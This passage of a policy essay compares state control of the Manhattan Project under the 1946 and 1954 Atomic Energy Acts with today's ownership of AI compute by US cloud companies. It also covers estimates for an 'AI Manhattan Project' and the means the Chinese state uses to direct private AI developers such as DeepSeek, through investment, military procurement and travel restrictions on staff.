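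Groves also had unusual freedom to sign contracts. In *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3* (Voices of the Manhattan Project), Nichols recalls that in April 1944 Under Secretary of War Patterson delegated the Secretary's full war powers to Groves. Contracts above $5 million needed Groves's approval. The War Department hid the money inside much larger appropriations, and for most of the war only three members of each house of Congress knew what it was for. Other members began to ask questions in the spring of 1945.

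To keep the project secret, Groves divided it into compartments and told people only what they needed for their own task. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Robert S. Norris Interview*, his biographer calls this an obsession and cites the plutonium shipments from Hanford to Los Alamos as a perfect example. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

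Compartments kept secrets from some spies, but others learned enough for the Soviets to copy the Nagasaki bomb. They also kept politicians from interfering. Atomic Archive argues that this was secrecy's great advantage, because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. For example, two DuPont engineers and an Army officer chose the Hanford site after about two weeks of searching. The government then took over an area half the size of Rhode Island without telling the residents, the state government or the state's members of Congress what the land was for. It still had to pay the owners, and Groves complained about having to deal with the civil courts, which Beria did not have to do in the Soviet Union.

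### From wartime command to legal monopoly

These powers depended on the war and on the president's support. After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would own the plants and the bombs in peacetime. The Army backed the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually Truman rejected it for giving the military too much power, an argument atomic scientists pressed hard. Time's *The Atomic Age* describes scientists rushing from their laboratories to lobby against the bill. Some believed nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error, and a few talked of breaking the Army's secrecy rules to force a showdown.

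Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. In a letter to McMahon dated 2 February 1946, Truman called for an all-civilian commission and for the government to be the only owner and producer of fissile material (Truman Library, 1946). That month, news broke that a spy ring in Canada had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, which strengthened the case for military control. McMahon got the bill through after accepting a committee of military officers to advise the civilian commissioners. The main fight was therefore over which part of the government should control atomic energy, and few people argued for private ownership of fissile material.

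The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of every plant that produced fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run the Commission's plants, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission. The Commission also owned all the fissile material in the country, including any that a company legally made in privately funded research. The company received compensation and might be allowed to keep the material. Uranium mines could remain privately owned, but once the ore was out of the ground, nobody could sell or move it without a license, except in insignificant quantities.

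The law controlled information more broadly than property. It defined "restricted data" as all data on atomic weapons, making fissile material, or using fissile material for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. The definition applied regardless of who had made a discovery or paid for the work. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. Contractors' employees needed an FBI check before they could see restricted data.

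Congress also banned new patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. It ordered inventors to report new discoveries to the Commission, generally within 60 days.

Only the Commission could make atomic bombs, and it needed the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. The law transferred all existing weapons from the Army to the Commission, but the president could order the Commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces. Truman turned down a military request for custody in 1948 and released the first complete weapons to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War. The Soviet armed forces did not hold their country's first bombs either, but internal orders set that arrangement, whereas the American one was set by a published law that Congress could amend.

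### The case for and against the monopoly

The argument for the monopoly was mainly about safety. Herbert Brownell, Attorney General under President Eisenhower, later said in a speech that Congress had written the law when fear of the atom's destructive force "wholly overshadowed its promise of commercial use" (Department of Justice, 1957).

A second argument, about fairness, was that taxpayers had paid for the entire field, so private firms should not profit from it. Senator Eugene Millikin used it to defend the patent rules against critics who called them "socialistic" and predicted the end of American free enterprise. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the blog Atomic Insights, describes the dispute and quotes Byron Miller, one of the law's drafters. It also suggests that Millikin may have been protecting an investment in a rival fuel. That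 would be a reason to distrust him, but the argument about taxpayers doesn't depend on his motives.

Private monopoly was also a worry, because opening the field at once would have favored the handful of wartime contractors that knew how to do the work. The 1946 law therefore directed the Commission to refuse or restrict any license that might help a company build a monopoly.

Inventors had the strongest complaint. *Slow Neutrons*, a history of Enrico Fermi's dispute with the government over royalties for a basic atomic patent, quotes a Senate hearing at which the chairman asked whether a man named Jones could make the greatest invention in the field and get no award for it. Some opponents of the patent rules suggested permanently secret patents as an alternative. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, an article by two lawyers who had worked on the legislation, rejects the idea because a patent gives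 an inventor the right to exclude others in return for publishing the invention.

By 1953 the Soviet Union had the bomb, so the US government's nuclear monopoly no longer protected a secret that only Americans knew. Eisenhower, who took office that January, thought high defense spending would weaken the economy. The government's monopoly on nuclear power was described as an "island of socialism" in a free-enterprise economy, according to a history from Idaho National Laboratory. In April the Commission was preparing, with Eisenhower's approval, to ask Congress to end the monopoly on fissile material for power, according to *Power from the Atom*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

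It was less clear whether companies wanted to enter the nuclear power business. Thomas Murray, a commissioner and by Time's account an ardent supporter of free enterprise, spent several years finding out. Time's *Atomic Age New Phase* cites his report that many firms were interested but all wanted the government to pay, in one way or another. This suggests that the law was only one of the obstacles, since nuclear power would still be expensive and unproven after a change in who could own a reactor.

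Congress opened atomic energy to private companies in stages. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under license, but the government still owned the nuclear material inside them, as Time's *What It Proposes* explained when the bill was before Congress. The act has a separate section on government ownership of all "special nuclear material", its new name for plutonium and enriched uranium. It also narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Brownell called the result a compromise between close government control and free markets.

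Ten years later, Congress also let private companies own nuclear fuel. According to the legal notes at CustomsMobile, Public Law 88-489, passed in 1964, deleted the statement that government ownership of all special nuclear material was essential to the nation's defense. Companies still needed a license to hold the fuel, and atomic weapons remained off limits.

### The two projects compared

The table sets the two projects against the four things a state can hold.

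| | Soviet project, 1945–1953 | American project, 1942–1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The state owned the country's plants and mines and took more ore from Eastern Europe | The government paid for and owned the main plants, but bought ore and equipment from private firms |
| People | Officials and scientists followed orders, and prisoners did much of the building | Companies worked under contract and their employees could quit; DuPont left after the war |
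| Legal monopoly | Part of the planned economy from the start | None until August 1946; secrecy and wartime priority served instead |
| Knowledge | State institutes, with help from espionage and German specialists | Universities and private companies |

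## Who owns frontier AI capability today?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop two of the leading families of models, own very little hardware and rent nearly everything they use. At Hanford, the government owned the reactors and DuPont knew how to run them. In AI, hardware and expertise are often split in the same way, but between private companies.

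Governments own very little frontier AI capability. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, earned 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue from "sovereign AI", its name for projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own computing capacity. National governments promote these projects, but companies generally own them, according to Epoch AI.

### Counting the chips

No public register shows who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer sold, using financial reports and typical prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, and analysts have estimated how much each one buys. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 21 percent of that revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, and 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. It assigns the chips that Google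 and Amazon design to those companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts different chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of simple (8-bit) calculations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, Google owned about 5 million of them, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of Google's were TPUs, which Google designs itself.

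These figures are rough. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to a chip's performance on real work. Chips also take weeks or months to get from the factory into a data center, so some of the 20 million were not yet running. About a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips went to buyers that Epoch AI cannot count separately, many of them probably smaller cloud companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had been counting some of Oracle's chips twice, which had added about 5 percent to the world total.

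"Ownership" is also a loose term here, because Epoch AI credits chips to the company that controls them, even if outside investors own a share. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a tally of the big companies' capital spending, Meta has only a 20 percent stake in large data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease once they open. Still, none of these problems is big enough to push the five companies out of first place.

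The bigger weakness is age, because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total to around 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Google has kept buying. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, though some may have gone to outside customers such as Anthropic.

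### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a second set of estimates, which cover how much compute the leading American developers use, regardless of who owns it. The middle estimates and ranges in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
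|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most certain, because the company has published the electrical power of the data centers it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, because neither parent company says how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of the business.

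OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range comes mostly from uncertainty about the delay between selling a chip and switching it on. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running and OpenAI had 11 percent of them. If it is six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was nearly 15 percent.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million, probably less than half of the working total. Much of the rest is used for more routine work. Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google uses about half of its machine-learning capacity for cloud customers. Smaller developers and companies running freely downloadable models also use a good deal.

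The two biggest renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a growing share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world total. Both companies also rent from competitors. Anthropic gets chips from Google, which makes rival models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year, along with part of a second site. The two companies may not keep relying on rented hardware, as both are reportedly interested in owning their own, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

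### Taking over one lab

Suppose the US government took over OpenAI, leaving aside whether it legally could, and left every other company alone. It would get the weights of all OpenAI's models, released or not, along with the code and data used to train them and the records of past experiments. It would also take on the company's contracts with staff, landlords and customers, and a service with around a billion users.

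A government that took over OpenAI would get very few chips. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI uses belong mainly to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the government would have to rent them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Serving users took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so closing the commercial service would free a lot of it for research, but taxpayers would then have to cover the rent.

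It also would not control the supply of new chips. Nvidia would still design most of them, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company would make them, and the cloud companies would decide where to install them. A developer that stopped adding chips would quickly fall behind rivals that quadruple their compute every year.

Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers on servers that OpenAI does not operate, so OpenAI would not be the only company holding the weights. Epoch AI thinks that counting the compute Microsoft uses for this would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent. A government that wanted to control access to the models would therefore have to deal with the cloud companies too.

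If the government took over an AI company, the staff would be the hardest part to keep. When General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford, an engineer who wanted to keep running plutonium reactors had to stay, because no other American employer had any. An OpenAI researcher who disliked working for the government could do much the same job at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Those companies already compete fiercely for such people. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta.

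A government that took over Google instead would get much more, because Google has its own chips, data centers and frontier lab. The government would also get a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud service that holds other companies' data, and it would still need outside factories to make the chips.

### Private spending and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US output in its peak year, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI by Berg and Ho (2025). US output in 1944 was about $224 billion, so 0.4 percent was roughly $900 million, or two-fifths of the $2.2 billion that Groves spent in total. The same share of US output in 2025 was about $122 billion. NASA's peak share during the Apollo program was twice as large, equal to about $244 billion of 2025 output.

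Private companies now spend far more than either. Fitzgerald totals the 2026 capital spending forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have given investors at $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The plans grew during the year. Alphabet had forecast $175–185 billion in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84 percent from a year earlier.

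That is a little over 2 percent of US output for the year, between five and six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. But Amazon's total includes warehouses, and about a third of its spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business. Without a third of Amazon's total, the figure is still about 2 percent, or five times the Manhattan Project's share. Some of the money also goes to data centers abroad or to ordinary cloud computing. On the other hand, the figure covers only four companies and leaves out their wages and electricity, whereas Groves's accounts included the cost of running his plants.

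The funding also differs. Congress paid for the bomb and didn't need to make a profit from it. The cloud companies have been paying largely out of their earnings, and they are running short of cash. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Over the previous twelve months the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In June, Epoch AI expected the five big owners' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations that same quarter. Further growth on this scale increasingly depends on lenders and investors, who can decide to stop funding it.

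### An "AI Manhattan Project"

Berg and Ho wrote their study in July 2025, after a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can. They assumed that the US government would start such a project with plenty of political support, that it would pool the private sector's AI chips, and that spending would reach the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They did not specify how secret the project would be or how much it would rely on companies.

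Both estimates are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. The first is based on Apollo-level spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going to things other than hardware. It assumes that chips' computing power per dollar grows 30 percent a year and that a 100-day run achieves 40 percent of their peak speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second estimate extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and pools all the resulting American chips, about 27 million H100-equivalents, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

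The study's main estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is around 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the chips with no extra spending would account for about one of those years, because it would give the biggest project four or five times as much compute.

Berg and Ho thought electricity would be manageable. They estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027. That estimate looks optimistic, because OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 imply about four times the study's power per H100-equivalent. Even after two years of the efficiency gains that the study assumes, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts. The gap probably arises largely because the study assumes 40 percent utilization,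 which lowers its power estimate.

The doubts listed in the study are more about timing and supply. A government might launch such a project only during a crisis over Taiwan, when chips would be hardest to get. Each big jump in scale also requires trial runs that take time regardless of funding.

Private spending has since passed the level assumed in the study's second method, which put the average cost of American AI hardware at about $230 billion a year. Only part of the four companies' $720–740 billion goes on hardware, but Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical spending in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment. If the other three spent a similar share, the total would be well over $400 billion in 2026.

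The chips have arrived early too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which suggests about 14 million H100-equivalents there at the end of 2025. The world's stock was tripling each year, so the United States probably passed 27 million during 2026, a year or more ahead of the study's date. (The comparison slightly flatters the real build-out, because the study counted only Nvidia chips.)

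A national project would therefore add less money than its supporters might expect. It could still use most of the chips for one model, which no company can do now. At fourfold growth, OpenAI would have about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and it would use them to serve customers as well as for research. To get the rest of the chips, a government would have to take computing power from rival developers and from every other business that rents it.

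### The Chinese companies

China has a similar divide between owners and users, but outsiders know much less about it. Epoch AI puts all buyers in mainland China in one category and gives no figures for individual companies. The category covers companies based in China, so it does not imply that the state owns the chips, though some developers have state investors.

| Company | Models | Chips |
|---|---|---|
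| Alibaba | Qwen | Owns chips and rents them out through its cloud |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Owns chips and rents them out through its cloud |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | Doubao | Owns chips and also rents from Oracle |
| Huawei | Pangu | Designs Ascend chips, sells them and runs its own data centers |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Has some chips through the hedge fund behind it |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Appears to rent most of its compute |

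The start-ups are small next to the companies that back or supply them. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's account, values the independent Chinese labs at a combined $160 billion or so and the technology companies backing them at more than $1.5 trillion. Low revenue is a greater weakness. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, which leaves them less to spend on chips.

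By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, including Huawei's chips, or just over 5 percent of the world's total. Smugglers brought in additional chips, in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines court cases with reporting on China's black market and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figures put China's total at roughly 1.9 million, only a little more than OpenAI alone was using.

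Other estimates are somewhat higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million by estimating how much computing Chinese AI requires. A colleague who counted supply independently got nearly the same answer, although the author admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Epoch AI's newer analysis of customs records, from October 2026, puts about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 in China. That fits a total of around 2 million at the end of 2025, and more by now.

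These totals don't show how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be a lot. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, Chinese developers would be renting several times as much compute abroad as they own at home. A foreign government can also cut off access to rented chips much more easily than to owned ones.

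Huawei is China's main hope of replacing foreign chips, and by rated speed it has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI compute there. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

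Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these numbers suggest. In October 2026 the best downloadable model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap may be different in other fields, but this one fits Bengio and colleagues' estimate of less than a year.

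OpenAI's compute doubles about every six or seven months. If compute were all that mattered, a Chinese developer that many months behind would need about half as much as the leading American developers. Chinese developers seem unlikely to have that much, since at least six companies share a national stock about the size of OpenAI's. They may be renting heavily abroad or getting more out of each chip. Following probably also takes less compute than leading, because a developer that comes second already knows what can be done.

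## How does the Chinese state direct AI companies it does not own?

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, so the government cannot run them through a ministry, the way the Soviet leadership ran its factories. Officials can instead buy from the companies, invest in them, keep their engineers in the country, cancel their sale to foreigners and restrict what they export. Most of these powers are better suited to blocking a company's actions than to directing them.

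### Civil-military fusion

Chinese leaders have tried to join the civilian and defense economies since 1978, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, both to help the economy and to make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced civil-military fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it central to his defense policy. Under Xi, civilian companies are also meant to help the armed forces. His government wants private firms to compete for defense contracts because the state-owned arms industry has long been inefficient. Officials now mention fusion less often in public, but their goals appear to be the same.

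The Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, a Communist Party body chaired by Xi, has overseen military-civil fusion policy since 2017. Provinces have their own fusion offices, and a defense industry agency under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses weapons makers. Like Beria's Special Committee, the commission puts party leaders above the ministries, but it covers the whole economy and mostly sets policies for other bodies to carry out.

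Chinese law obliges companies to help the state in some circumstances. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the government can requisition civilian equipment and premises after the state declares a mobilization, but must compensate the owners. Neither law requires an AI developer to bid for military contracts or design a model for the armed forces in peacetime.

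The government relies on encouragement for that kind of work. McFaul and colleagues explain that even a small military contract can be attractive because it can lead to further work open only to invited companies, often at better margins than civilian work. Registered military suppliers also get subsidies and a better reputation.

### The new national system

The new national system is a broader policy of concentrating state and private resources on chosen technologies. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025) reports that Xi told the Politburo on 25 April 2025 that AI development should make full use of the system. On 3 June the industry ministry met to turn this into a plan. It promised more computing power, shared industrial datasets, technical standards, tax incentives and faster use of large models in manufacturing. Official sources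 had already credited the same system with China's progress in vaccines, semiconductors and lunar exploration.

Chinese leaders trace the approach to "two bombs, one satellite", the state program that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. Its organization was close to the Soviet model. From 1962, a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could call on ministries, factories and institutes across the country. The state had taken over private industry in the 1950s, so Zhou, like Beria, had no private owners to deal with.

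The claimed descent is therefore only partly convincing. The committee at the top and the choice of a few national goals resemble the earlier system, but much of the talent and equipment now belongs to companies with customers and shareholders. The word "new" in the name refers to the system's need to work in a market economy.

Johnson argues that companies give up a lot to take part. They get easier access to capital, contracts and state data, but in return they must follow the party's priorities. Under a 2025 intellectual property plan, firms in major state projects must contribute their own patents and other intellectual property to national pools and accept centralized arbitration, a result Johnson calls "unambiguous state integration".

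That seems too strong for the evidence. The duty to pool intellectual property applies to firms that join major state projects, and a company with enough money of its own can stay out. Johnson also forecast that companies like DeepSeek would increasingly share data and coordinate their research with the state, but when DeepSeek raised money a year later, its founder gave up very little control.

### What the military buys

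McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published the notices between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, then checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly, so the contracts cover logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models.

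At least 1,560 organizations won a contract, and the study focuses on the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that report no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010.

Established suppliers still won the most contracts individually. Of the 15 organizations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. The leading state-owned winners were three conglomerates that make military electronics, spacecraft and weapons.

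Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. DeepSeek raised almost thirty times that total in October 2026. The number of notices grew by 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16 percent.

The figures leave out classified contracts, so the PLA certainly bought more AI than they show. They probably also overstate how private the suppliers are, because the researchers relied on what companies reported about themselves. The researchers say many of the apparently private firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

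Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* covers a narrower group of contracts, those for tools based on DeepSeek's models. During about six months of 2025, dozens of documents on a PLA procurement site called for such tools, and private companies won a majority of the contracts. The article does not give an exact count. The site carries around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny part of military buying.

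One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company from a coal-mining region. It builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. The Jamestown Foundation suggests that private firms did well because state-owned companies are more cautious and slower to adopt new technology. It also infers that the traditional suppliers could not meet demand, but a few large orders to one private firm are weak evidence for that.

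These tenders are limited evidence about the state's power over DeepSeek. The winners were contractors building on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA didn't need the company's permission or help.

The PLA might later need help from DeepSeek's own staff. Researchers at a Chinese artillery academy found that DeepSeek's compact V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Contractors can adjust a published model, but the people who trained it would be better able to fix a deep fault. It would then matter whether the state could order them to do the work.

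### Is fusion as strong as US officials say?

The Chinese military advertises thousands of small contracts and invites bids, which it would have less reason to do if companies routinely handed over whatever it wanted. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, said that Chinese law required companies to share technology with the military. China's intelligence law does give this claim some support, because its wording is broad and a company would find it hard to refuse a request.

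McFaul and colleagues describe the results of Chinese procurement reform as mixed. Newer and smaller companies still face barriers, and the researchers could not tell whether fusion policy explained the private firms' share of the contracts, since those firms may simply have had better products.

Johnson's article has the best reply to this skepticism. A data center or an openly published model can serve the state's goals even if its owner never signs a military contract, so counting contracts misses much of what the armed forces gain. That is true, but it would be nearly as true of any country with a large AI industry, so it doesn't show that fusion policy has made Chinese companies especially useful to the PLA. The legal powers are a better reason for concern, since the government could use them much more heavily in a crisis than it does now.

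In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing mainly restricts their business with the US Defense Department. It is weak evidence of how much military work the three companies do, because American law defines such companies broadly. The Pentagon can list a firm as a contributor to military-civil fusion because it received certain kinds of state help or has links to a fusion industrial zone, without showing that it sold anything to the PLA. The Pentagon may also be focusing on the wrong companies, because McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the less traditional suppliers in their data were under no US sanctions.

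### Money

Chinese technology companies find it hard to avoid state money. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, by one data provider's count. The money comes through national funds, local governments' investment companies, state-owned firms and privately managed funds. A young company that displeases officials could therefore quickly run short of investors.

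DeepSeek is hard for the state to direct because it had plenty of other backers. It took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports earlier speculation that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round. The largest investor was instead DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money. China's national AI fund invested about 1 billion yuan for a stake of roughly 0.28 percent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

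State investors put much more into DeepSeek in October, supplying about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan it raised, compared with 2 percent in June. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by the American outlet The Information, names China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life among these investors. The national AI fund added another 1 billion yuan.

DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the round, partly because chips were getting more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's value after the round at 615.5 billion yuan.

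The table shows who owned DeepSeek's main operating company in November, using registry figures from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Shareholder | Stake (percent) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.70 | Partnership that holds most of Liang's indirect stake |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60 | Founder's direct stake |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.27 | Partnership for the October investors |
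| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.04 | Partnership for the June investors |
| National AI fund | 0.39 | State fund's direct stake |

Liang directly and indirectly holds about 67.4 percent of DeepSeek, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is about 170 times the national AI fund's stake, though a fairer comparison is with the roughly 5 percent that all state investors hold together. The October round created about 17.4 percent of the company's shares, and state investors took 27 percent of those, or 4.7 percent of the company. The rest of their holding is what remains of the fund's June stake.

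Nearly all of that 5 percent carries no voting rights. Outside investors in both rounds put their money into partnerships and got no votes, except for the national AI fund in June (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages the October partnership.

According to 川观新闻, the national AI fund again bought its shares directly in October. But other state investors seem to have had little bargaining power. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that at least one stayed out because its own rules did not let it invest through such a structure. Some investors asked for better terms and learned there was almost no room to negotiate.

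The national AI fund's direct stake in DeepSeek, 0.39 percent, is far too small to let it block a decision or choose a research project. The stake may still be worth having, because Chinese company law lets shareholders in a company of this type ask to see its accounts, which would give the government a regular view of DeepSeek's finances.

The government has more power over DeepSeek's next financial steps. The company has hired Citic Securities, a state-owned broker, to prepare a share listing in Shanghai, which needs the approval of the stock exchange and the securities regulator. Officials could block the listing and leave investors without an easy way to sell their shares. If a company had fewer backers than DeepSeek, officials could withhold its next round of funding. State investors can also ask such a company for something in return, such as a factory in their province or an agreement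 to use Chinese chips.

### Party committees and special shares

A small shareholding can give the state more power if it comes with special rights, an arrangement often called a "golden share". In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got to appoint one of its three directors. A state-appointed director hears about plans early and can object to them, though the other two directors can outvote that person unless the company's rules prevent it.

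The Communist Party also works inside private companies. Its constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires companies to accommodate its activities. The party committee in a state-owned company helps make major decisions, but in a private company its formal job is to see that the company follows the law and party policy. It can warn managers against a project that officials would dislike, but it has no formal power to set a research plan.

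### People

In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. China already had such rules for nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the new restrictions informal and says they began at DeepSeek earlier in the year. Employers asked senior researchers to hand over their passports.

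By late September the restrictions had reached some families. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, relays a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for short holidays. The list is expected to grow, but it is unclear whether it includes every restricted employee's family. One suspected reason for the rule is to stop whole families from leaving for good.

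A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September lets the authorities bar people from leaving China if they are suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that could threaten industrial or technological security (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). The official July announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), gave more space to safety warnings for tourists and mentioned only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures".

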